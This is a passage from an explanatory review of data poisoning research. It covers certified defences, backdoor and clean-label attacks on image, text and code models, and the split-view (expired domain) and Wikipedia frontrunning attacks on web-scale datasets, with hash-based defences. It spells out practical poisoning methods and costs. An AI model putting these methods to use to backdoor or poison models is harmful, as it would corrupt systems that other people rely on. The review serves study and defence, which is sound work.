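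Two conditions favoured TRIM. It was given the number of poisoned points, which a real defender would have to guess, and OptP calculates its poison against a victim without a defence. In 2020, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* still considered TRIM the state of the art, though there were few defences to choose from. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, from the same year, presented a stronger attack and a defence that it reports to be more effective, and argued that TRIM's running time could grow exponentially in the worst case.

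### Certified limits on the damage

TRIM is a form of data sanitisation, which removes suspicious points from the training data. A sanitisation method that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack could do, given a particular filter and dataset.

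They studied two filters for data with two classes. The sphere filter removes points that are too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter draws a line between the two class centres and measures distance only along that line. Let F be the set of points that pass both filters, and let the attacker add ε poisoned points for every clean one. For any parameters θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of any point in F).

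The victim chooses the parameters θ with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data. For any θ, that total is at most U(θ), the total loss under the worst poison that the filter lets through. The victim's lowest total therefore cannot exceed the smallest value of U. Because losses are never negative, the loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed that value either, so the smallest value of U limits the damage. An algorithm finds this limit by alternating between choosing the worst permitted point for the current model and making a small update to the model. The points it chooses make up an attack that often comes close to the limit.

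The certificate assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter. It also requires clean data for the calculation and a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues meant it for assessing defences during design, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

The results depended heavily on the data. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, no attack could raise an SVM's error above 7 per cent, even with 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. For Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, the limit was 10 per cent. But on IMDB film reviews, 3 poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker many ways to change a review without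 moving it far from the centre of its class.

These figures assume a filter that knows the true class centres. A real filter has to estimate them from data that may include the poison, so the attacker can move the centres too. With 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, moving the centres raised the error on the 1s and 7s to 40 per cent, compared with at most 7 per cent for the ideal filter. With 5 or fewer per 100, the digit data were still safe from the attack.

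### Attacks that pass the filters

A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) designed three attacks to get past five filters. Two of these were the sphere and slab filters. Of the others, one removed points far from their nearest neighbours, another removed points that departed from the main patterns of variation in the data, and the third removed points that a model trained on all the data fitted badly. Each filter discarded 5 per cent of every class, more than the 3 per cent of poison that the attacker added.

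The attacks place many poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours, unlike a lone outlier. The cluster also pulls the model towards itself, so its points no longer fit badly. In the regression example, this takes only two poisoned points at (4,0). The line fitted to all seven points then has a slope of 0.27, and the residual is 1.8 for each poisoned point and 2.2 for the clean point (4,4). A filter that drops the worst-fitting point would discard (4,4) and keep the poison.

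Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned points does not weaken an attack on an SVM. Under mild conditions, the attacker can use copies of just two points, one for each class, to produce any model they could produce with many different points. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ. Clustering works less well against the sphere and slab filters, because a small amount of poison hardly moves the class centres. For these filters, the attacks only consider points that the filters would accept.

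Two of the attacks also avoid most of the difficulty of the bilevel problem by choosing the target parameters before searching for poison. The attacker trains a model on the clean data plus mislabelled test examples, which yields "decoy" parameters that do badly on the test set but fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that leads the victim's training to those parameters. The faster of the two attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails to 17 per cent in 27 seconds, compared with 286 minutes for an attack that follows the gradient.

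With 3 per cent poisoned data, the strongest attack raised the error on the Enron emails from 3 to 24 per cent and on the IMDB reviews from 12 to 29 per cent, whichever of the five filters the victim used. The gradient attack had no appreciable effect on the 1s and 7s, as the certificates had predicted.

Poisoning 3 per cent of the data can add 20 points of error because a few extreme points can outweigh many ordinary ones in an SVM's loss, which grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. If the victim could find the rule that misclassifies the fewest training examples, as in Kearns and Li's analysis, the same share of poison could add only about 3 points of error, at least on the training data. That search is usually too slow, so an SVM minimises its own loss as a substitute. In these tests, stronger regularisation, the penalty on large weights, often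 made the damage worse, since it left the model less able to fit the poison and the clean data at the same time.

### How much the attacker had to know

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sees the clean training data, the test examples and the victim's training procedure. Biggio and colleagues had already called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption". Koh and colleagues defended such assumptions on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

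The attackers also had unusual control over the data. They chose the labels of their poisoned examples, whereas the spammer in the SpamBayes study could never get an attack email labelled as legitimate. Against text classifiers, they added lists of word counts that need not correspond to any readable email or review. A poison share of 3 per cent meant about 124 emails in the Enron experiments, but would mean millions of items in a web-scale dataset.

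Attackers can do without some of this knowledge. When Jagielski and colleagues calculated the poison from a substitute dataset rather than the real training data, most attacks worked about as well as before, although one on house prices lost half its effect. Knowledge of the learning algorithm seems to matter more. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison transferred well between two linear classifiers, less well from a linear classifier to a small neural network, and not at all to the convolutional network. Koh and colleagues' attacks mostly still worked when the victim used a different loss function or training method, but the filter that removes badly fitting points then became much more effective.

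Even with full knowledge, an attacker may achieve little on some datasets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks against linear classifiers without any filter, again with 3 per cent poison. The best attack added less than 4 percentage points to the error rate on the digits 1 and 7, about 9 on Dogfish and over 30 on Enron. The four attacks usually did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggested that the differences between datasets were due to the data.

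For data from bell-shaped distributions, Suya and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can withstand the best possible attack if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the attacker can choose only from a small range of points. The same factors largely explained the differences between the real datasets. A low error rate before the attack does not reliably indicate safety. When the researchers removed the 3 per cent of Enron emails closest to the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, which are the hardest to classify, poisoning the remaining data still raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

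## 2017 to 2022: targeted errors and hidden triggers from very little data

Any routine test will reveal a general loss of accuracy, and causing one usually takes a lot of poisoned data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that most earlier studies let the attacker supply a significant part of the training set, for example 20 per cent. Neural networks also seemed hard to damage, judging by a small test that Muñoz-González and colleagues ran on a convolutional network.

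From 2017, researchers increasingly studied attackers who want a model to make one chosen mistake and otherwise behave normally. Large networks are vulnerable to this kind of attack because they have enough parameters to memorise individual training examples, so they can fit a few unusual ones without changing their answers on other inputs.

### Backdoors with false labels

In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the attacker is an outsourced trainer who controls the whole training process. For handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a trigger of one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, and mislabelled the copies. In one version, they labelled each copy as the next digit up. The trained network gave the false label to over 99 per cent of test images with the trigger. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48 per cent, compared with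 0.50 per cent for a network without a backdoor.

The corner is dark in every clean image, so a bright pixel there always indicates the false label, and training strengthens the weights that detect it. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. The attack worked when triggered images made up 10 per cent of the training set.

They also attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. With a trigger the size of a sticky note, the detector classified 90 to 94 per cent of stop signs as speed limits, depending on the trigger's design. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow note on it. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly but only 61.6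 per cent of signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, classified 70.2 per cent of the triggered signs correctly.

Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only add images and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they took a photo of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten experiments, the system then identified the photo, and every new noisy version of it, as the second person.

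A backdoor that works for anyone needs more poisoned images. The researchers pasted the same pair of glasses onto 57 faces of different people and labelled them all with the target's name. After training, about 90 per cent of faces with those glasses passed as the target, while accuracy on ordinary faces stayed about 98 per cent. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor. The 57 images were about 0.01 per cent of the collection, but at least a tenth of the images under the target's name if the target had an average number of photos.

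Real glasses worked less reliably. Five volunteers posed in sunglasses at five angles. For each volunteer tested, the poisoned data included photos of the other four wearing the sunglasses. With 40 poisoned images, two of the five passed as the target from every angle, but the other three still failed at some angles with 200 images.

Both kinds of backdoor depend on false labels, which a person checking the data could spot. Chen and colleagues therefore had in mind an attacker who was an insider or had infiltrated the team that collects the data.

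### Clean labels and feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an honest expert labels every image, and the attacker can't alter the input at test time either. The attacker wants the model to mistake one particular picture, the target t, for another class. Suppose t shows a fish and the attacker wants the answer "dog". The attack starts from a picture of a dog, called the base b, and searches for an image x that minimises

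‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the image's features, the list of numbers that the network computes for x just before its final layer. The first term pulls the features towards those of the fish. The second keeps the pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. The result still looks like a dog, so the expert labels it "dog", but its features are close to those of the fish. To fit the label, training has to move the boundary between the classes until the poisoned image is on the dog side, and the nearby fish picture usually ends up there too.

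Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on transfer learning, in which the victim takes a network trained by someone else and retrains only its final layer. They used 1,801 pictures of dogs and fish, one of them poisoned. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, the attack succeeded every time, and average accuracy fell by just 0.2 percentage points. The task was easy for the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poisoned one.

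A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained all the layers, because the early layers learned to tell the poison from the target and the poison's features moved back among those of its own class. The researchers therefore blended a copy of the target, at 30 per cent opacity, into 50 different base images. Because the network had to separate the target from so many different images, it tended to pull the target into the wrong class along with them. This attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. The 50 images were 0.1 per cent of the training set, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

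The attacker in these experiments knew the model's parameters but not its training data, which is plausible when the victim starts from a well-known public network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) attacked unknown networks by surrounding the target with several poisoned images in feature space, a method later called the convex polytope attack.

### Gradient matching

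Feature collision works poorly when the victim starts from random weights, because the features the attacker used to make the poison do not exist yet. *MetaPoison* (2020) presented the first clean-label attack to succeed in this setting. The attack approximates the bilevel problem behind the earlier attacks by looking only a few training steps ahead. This still takes a lot of computation, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) put at 8,893 passes through the training data.

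Geiping and colleagues found a cheaper method. An attacker without restrictions would simply add the target picture to the training set with the wrong label. At each step, that example would push the network's parameters in a certain direction, given by its gradient. The attacker can't add the mislabelled picture, but can alter other, correctly labelled pictures so that together they push in the same direction. For P poisoned pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the attack chooses small changes Δᵢ that maximise

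cos( ∇_θL(x_t, y_adv), Σᵢ ∇_θL(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) ),

where x_t is the target, y_adv the wrong label and L the training loss. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a network with only two parameters, for example, the mislabelled target might push the parameters in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Two poisoned pictures that push them by (1.0, 0.2) and (−0.4, 0.6) would together push in that direction, though neither would alone.

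The attack matches the gradients for only one set of parameters, those of an already trained network, but the gradients change as a network learns. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, training on the poisoned data also teaches the network the attacker's error. They could not guarantee that the gradients would stay aligned, but in the network they examined, the alignment stayed positive throughout training.

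On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the attack altered 0.05 per cent of the training images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. ResNet-18, a common network, then gave the target image the attacker's chosen wrong label in 80 per cent of trials. Computing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for the *MetaPoison* method. The attacker knew the type of network but not its starting weights or the order of the training data.

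The attack also had to allow for data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly shifting and flipping training images. On CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the images poisoned, the success rate fell from 100 to 32.5 per cent when the victim used augmentation. Applying the same random changes while computing the poison raised the rate to 91 per cent. In a test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its models from the user, the wrong label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

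Filters that remove outliers did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images had features much like those of clean ones. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, weakened the attack. But getting the success rate below 15 per cent also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Re-testing the attacks under common conditions

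These success rates come from experiments with different networks, datasets and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created four published attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. The attacks were feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoor attacks with clean labels. Of the two backdoor attacks, the clean-label backdoor slightly distorts correctly labelled images and adds a patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives ordinary-looking images the features of images with a patch, so the patch never appears in the training data.

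Several assumptions turned out to matter:

- **Training method.** The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used an optimiser called Adam and no augmentation. With the more usual stochastic gradient descent and augmentation, their success rates fell from 92 to 51 per cent and from 88 to 19 per cent.
- **Network.** Some attacks had been tested only on small or unusual networks. Against ResNet-18, the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69 to 18 per cent. When the victim used a different type of network from the one that the attacker had prepared for, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.
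- **Target picture.** Flipping the target from left to right reduced feature collision to 7 per cent. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a physical object can't predict the exact picture it will take.
- **Visible changes.** Some "clean-label" images were so distorted that a person would notice. One poisoned cat was unrecognisable. Limiting the change to 8 levels per pixel weakened every attack.

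The original papers had also tested few pairs of classes. Their transfer learning experiments used overlapping data for the first and second rounds of training, which is unusual in practice.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a benchmark that used random targets, kept the 8-level limit and poisoned 1 per cent of the training data. It included two newer attacks, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, a relative of convex polytope. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

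| Attack | Original setting, re-created | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |

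Most of the attacks were therefore much weaker than published, at least against a victim who trains in the usual way on a network the attacker doesn't know. Gradient matching held up best in training from scratch, but on a second dataset Bullseye Polytope beat it by 44 to 32 per cent. Geiping and colleagues showed that attackers can repair some of the weakness against unknown networks. Against VGG11, poison computed on ResNet-18 alone succeeded 8 per cent of the time, and poison computed on three types of network at once, including VGG11, succeeded 35 per cent of the time.

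Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned whether the share of poisoned data is a useful measure. When they kept it at 1 per cent and changed the size of the dataset, attack success rates varied widely, with no consistent trend.

All six attacks in the benchmark had to get past a person who looks at the images and their labels, and much of their difficulty comes from that restriction. The benchmark did not cover backdoors that use false labels, such as those of Gu and Chen.

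### Data that nobody checks

By 2021 some of the most capable image models were learning from data that no person had reviewed. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learned from pictures and captions collected from the web. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Its training method, called contrastive learning, moves each picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

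Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked contrastive models without elaborate optimisation. They added the target picture to the training set several times, each time with a different caption that mentioned the wrong class. Using different captions matters because the model could learn a single false pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the picture's. With many captions, moving the picture's embedding is easier. Removing duplicate pictures would not stop this attack, since a little random noise makes the copies differ.

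Poisoning three pairs in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.0001 per cent, made the model assign the target to the chosen class, one of 1,000, in 40 per cent of trials. Poisoning 15 pairs in a dataset of 15 million succeeded 20 per cent of the time. A backdoor attack that put a small checkered patch on 300 different pictures, 0.01 per cent of the smaller dataset, had a 50 per cent success rate. Earlier clean-label attacks on models with checked labels typically needed to poison about 1 per cent of the training data.

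Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset, measuring the backdoor's strength by how similar the model's outputs were for any two pictures with the patch. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. Larger models were easier to attack. A model with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. According to a review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, later work has extended attacks on contrastive learning to graphs and to federated learning, in which many participants jointly train a model.

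Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model guesses labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on the guesses it is confident in. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021), the attacker poisons only the unlabelled data, so there are no labels to falsify.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a particular picture of a dog a bird. The attacker picks a bird picture x′ that is in the labelled set and adds a series of blends between it and the dog picture x*,

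x_α = (1 − α)·x′ + α·x*, with α rising from 0 to 1.

The model first learns that x′ is a bird. The next picture in the series is almost identical, so the model predicts "bird" for that one too, trains on that prediction, and repeats the process with the next picture. In one run that Carlini recorded, the model classified x′ correctly after about ten passes through the data and gave the target the false label after about 80. The attack worked best with more blends near x′ than near the target.

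Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data succeeded in 67 per cent of trials on average across three image datasets and three leading training methods, and poisoning 0.5 per cent succeeded in 91 per cent. Each combination had only eight trials. A much larger experiment, which trained 1,600 models for less time, had a success rate of 51 per cent with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned.

Older training methods, which reached about 60 per cent accuracy, mostly resisted the attack. Carlini attributes this to better methods extracting more from unlabelled data, including the poison. However, more labelled examples often made a model safer because it had to guess less. The attacker also normally needs to know at least one labelled picture, but about half of the attacks with 1 per cent poison succeeded without that knowledge.

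### Attacks on text and code

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in text classifiers by poisoning 1 per cent of the data (*Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*). The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 80 per cent of texts containing the trigger. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) chose triggers that other people would write anyway, such as the title of a film (*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*). A company that used the poisoned model to measure opinion about the film would get a falsely favourable result from genuine reviews.

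They also kept the trigger phrase, a film's title, out of the poisoned examples, because a victim who notices strange results for one film can search the training data for its title. The attack starts with negative sentences about the film, labelled as positive, and replaces one word or piece of a word at a time until no part of the title is left. It uses gradients to choose replacements that keep the effect on the model. The finished examples are often ungrammatical.

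Wallace and colleagues added 50 such examples to 67,439 training sentences, about 0.07 per cent. The model then classified 49 per cent of negative sentences about the film as positive. The rate was 100 per cent when the added examples included the film's title. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Steering generated text was harder. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 online comments, plus 150 concealed examples meant to make it write negatively about a brand of phone. Nearly 20 per cent of the texts it produced about the phone were negative. With their defences, the researchers could easily find about half of the poisoned examples, but to find 90 per cent they had to inspect a large part of the training set.

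Code completion tools learn from public repositories, to which anyone can contribute. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, showed that a few specially written files in the training data could make such a tool suggest insecure code in situations the attacker chose. The attack could also make the insecure suggestion much more likely for a particular developer or project than for others. The defences the researchers tried were largely ineffective.

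### Falling shares and presumed access

The table lists the attacks by poison share.

| Study | Attacker's aim | Poisoned items | Poison share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier work, according to Chen and colleagues | Lower accuracy | – | e.g. 20% | – |
| Gu and colleagues | Trigger on digits | – | 10% | Successful; no exact rate for this share |
| Chan and colleagues | Trigger in text | – | 1% | Over 80% |
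| Shafahi and colleagues | One picture, clean labels | 50 | 0.1% | About 60% |
| Carlini | One picture, unlabelled data | About 50–600 | 0.1% | 67% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Chosen phrase, concealed | 50 | 0.07% | 49% |
| Geiping and colleagues | One picture, clean labels | Over 500 | 0.05% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Trigger on faces | 57 | 0.01% | About 90% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Trigger on captioned pictures | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
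| Carlini and Terzis | One captioned picture | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |

The rows differ in what the attacker knew and wanted, so the table doesn't show steady progress on a single problem. In 2017, Chen and colleagues already needed to poison only 0.01 per cent of the training data, using false labels. The percentage also fell partly because researchers used larger datasets.

In all of these studies, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, so it was certain to be included. This fits the scenario that Gu and colleagues studied, in which the attacker trains the model. Most of the later papers assumed an outsider who posts material online and waits for someone to collect it. Carlini and Terzis argued that a dataset nobody reviews is likely to attract at least one such attacker, but they too added the poison to their own copies of the data. Researchers took up the question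 of whether an outsider could get poison into a real web-scale training set in 2023.

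## 2023 onwards: whether an outsider can get data into a web-scale training set

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on what poisoned data can do to a model. Carlini and colleagues complained that this literature "first presumes an adversary can modify a training dataset" and only then examines how much damage the attacker could do, whether anyone would notice, and how to defend against it. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They thought one explanation was that researchers had ignored how an attacker would get the poison in. A slide from a talk on their work contrasts about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with "almost no 'real' attacks".

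An attacker who simply posts something online has to hope that a crawler finds it. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to poison a dataset without guessing which pages it will include, both of which exploit the way people publish and copy datasets. They assume that the attacker has little money or skill and no inside knowledge, but can read the published list of the dataset's sources. They also assume that everyone who builds or distributes the dataset is honest.

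### Split-view poisoning

The maintainers of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned pictures from the web, publish only an index of each picture's web address and caption, because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures from those addresses, often years later. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture there while the index stays the same. In split-view poisoning, an attacker does this so that people who download the dataset get a different picture from the one the maintainers saw.

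The easiest way to gain control of an address is to buy its domain name, the part that identifies the website. Registrars lease domain names for limited periods, and anyone can buy a name after its holder stops paying. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware or take over the email addresses attached to them. A poisoner who owns the domain doesn't need to know when the victim will download the dataset, because every later download will include the replaced pictures.

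Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar then offered it at the normal price. The table shows the results for six of the datasets. The last column gives the share of pictures that an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most pictures per dollar.

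| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

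At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy expired domains hosting at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it that day for less than $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

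The attack only reaches people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains, so its effect depends on whether anyone still does. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's pictures on the purchased domains, including some from all six. By this measure, people downloaded CC-3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least ten times. Over six months the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Their server answered every request for a picture with an error message, so nobody received anything harmful.

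### A simulated attack on LAION-400M

In Carlini and Terzis's earlier attacks on models trained with captioned pictures, the attacker supplied the pictures and wrote the captions. Someone who buys an expired domain can't write the captions, because they are in the index, and so has to find ones that already contain the right words.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether this was enough by changing their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake a certain picture for an apple, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word "apple" and belonged to pictures on buyable domains, then replaced all 1,000 pictures with the one they wanted misread. They did the same for nine other classes, using a different picture each time. In a second attack, they placed each of ten harmless pictures under 1,000 captions that the index labelled as unsafe, to try to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion,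 an image generator, block the harmless pictures. Each set of ten attacks used domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total.

The researchers then trained a CLIP model on the altered dataset. The first attack succeeded for 60 per cent of its pictures and the second for at least 90 per cent. These rates are rough, since each comes from only ten pictures and one trained model. All 20 attempts together poisoned at most 0.005 per cent of the dataset.

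However, the attacker's choice of target is limited. The researchers picked classes whose names appeared at least 1,000 times in captions on cheap domains, and a rarer word might not have appeared often enough. Spending $60 buys 40,000 pictures, but the attacker can't choose their captions, so a particular attack can cost more than the price per picture suggests.

### A search for earlier attacks

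Anyone could have bought these domains for years, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether somebody already had. They had kept the original pictures of CC-3M, which let them look for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. They found only one among the domains with more than ten pictures. It belonged to a domain reseller, who returned an advertisement in place of every picture.

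LAION-400M was harder to check. By August 2022 about 183 million of its pictures had changed at least slightly, so the researchers examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Some domains were for sale, many still belonged to their original owners, and none looked malicious. The researchers had only the embeddings of the original pictures to compare with, and an attacker can alter a picture without changing its embedding much. A large attack before August 2022 is therefore unlikely, but the search could have missed a small, careful one.

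### Frontrunning

The second attack, frontrunning, targets websites where an attacker can change a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia is the main example. It supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a later, much larger dataset. An attacker who knows when Wikipedia's next dump, or snapshot, will copy an article can edit it just before, and the dump will keep the edit even if an editor soon reverts it.

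In 2022 the time of copying was fairly easy to predict. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time of each dump as it happened. Several copying jobs then ran in parallel, and each worked through its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers. The whole process took nearly a day and ran at much the same speed every time. If t₀ is the start of the coming dump and tᵢ the moment it reaches article i, then

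tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where the times marked "prev" belong to the previous dump. If the previous dump reached the article on the Arden Mills bridge six hours after it started, the next one should reach it after about six hours too.

Wikimedia did not publish the time at which it copied each article, but that time can be estimated well from the published times of edits. Suppose the dump contains an edit made at 05:50 to an article just before the bridge article in the same job. The job copies articles in order, so it must have copied the bridge article after 05:50. If the dump lacks an edit made at 06:20 to an article further down the list, the job had already passed both articles by then. Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through such intervals for each job. The line was on average 27 minutes from the further end of the interval, so the average error was at most 27 minutes.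 Predictions for the next dump were mostly correct to within another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, on average.

### How the estimate of 6.5 per cent came about

To find out how long a malicious edit would last, the researchers then went through all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the words editors typically use to describe them. About 32 per cent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

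An attacker can fail by editing too late, after the dump has copied the article, or too early, so that an editor reverts the change before the copying. Let a be the adjustment that the attacker makes to the predicted time, for instance editing 40 minutes ahead of it. The share of edits that end up in the dump is then at least

A(a) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ) × (1 − lᵢ),

where D is the set of articles. For each article, lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes after the earliest time at which the dump could have copied it, and 0 otherwise. The probability that an editor reverts the change before the latest possible copying time is rᵢ. Suppose an attacker edits five articles. For three of them the edit might be too late, so they contribute nothing. The other two edits have a 30 and a 20 per cent chance of lasting until the latest possible copying time. The result is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.2)/5, or 10 per cent.

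Using real data and the best value of a, Carlini and colleagues got 6.5 per cent. This is far less than 32 per cent because the calculation assumes the worst case at both ends of every interval. The figure is the average chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the dump. To poison 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to vandalise every article once, which Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and bans on abusive users would almost certainly prevent. The researchers acknowledged that these obstacles, which they left out of the calculation, would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5 per cent. They also chose a with hindsight, but they allowed only one attempt per article, while a real attacker could repeat an edit to a few chosen pages.

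The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia because they considered that unethical, so they based their estimate entirely on how quickly editors dealt with other people's changes. Editors might react faster to a coordinated campaign. Later papers can easily leave out these qualifications. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, describes 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia as "modifiable under a conservative estimate".

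Many other language editions looked more vulnerable. Of the 35 the researchers analysed, 22 had a higher rate than English. The median across all 35 was 8.2 per cent and the maximum was 25.3 per cent. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

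The estimate describes the dumps as they worked in 2022. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs users to a new kind of export instead of the old XML dumps. The old process still exists, and according to a developer on Wikimedia Phabricator, there is no plan to stop it producing the file that contains the articles without their edit history. The 6.5 per cent figure may not apply to the new exports, because their timing may be easier or harder to predict.

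### Defences and what they cost

The standard remedy for split-view poisoning is the cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. The maintainers add the hash of every picture to the index, and the download program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. In 2022 only PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes, and most of the programs used to download them ignored the hashes.

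Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

The hash check guarantees that the picture is the one the maintainers saw, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, cropped or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M pictures they had downloaded in 2018 with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million originals, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the pictures still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but attackers can make a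 different picture with the same perceptual hash. The makers of LAION-400M made the check optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one", as the researchers put it.

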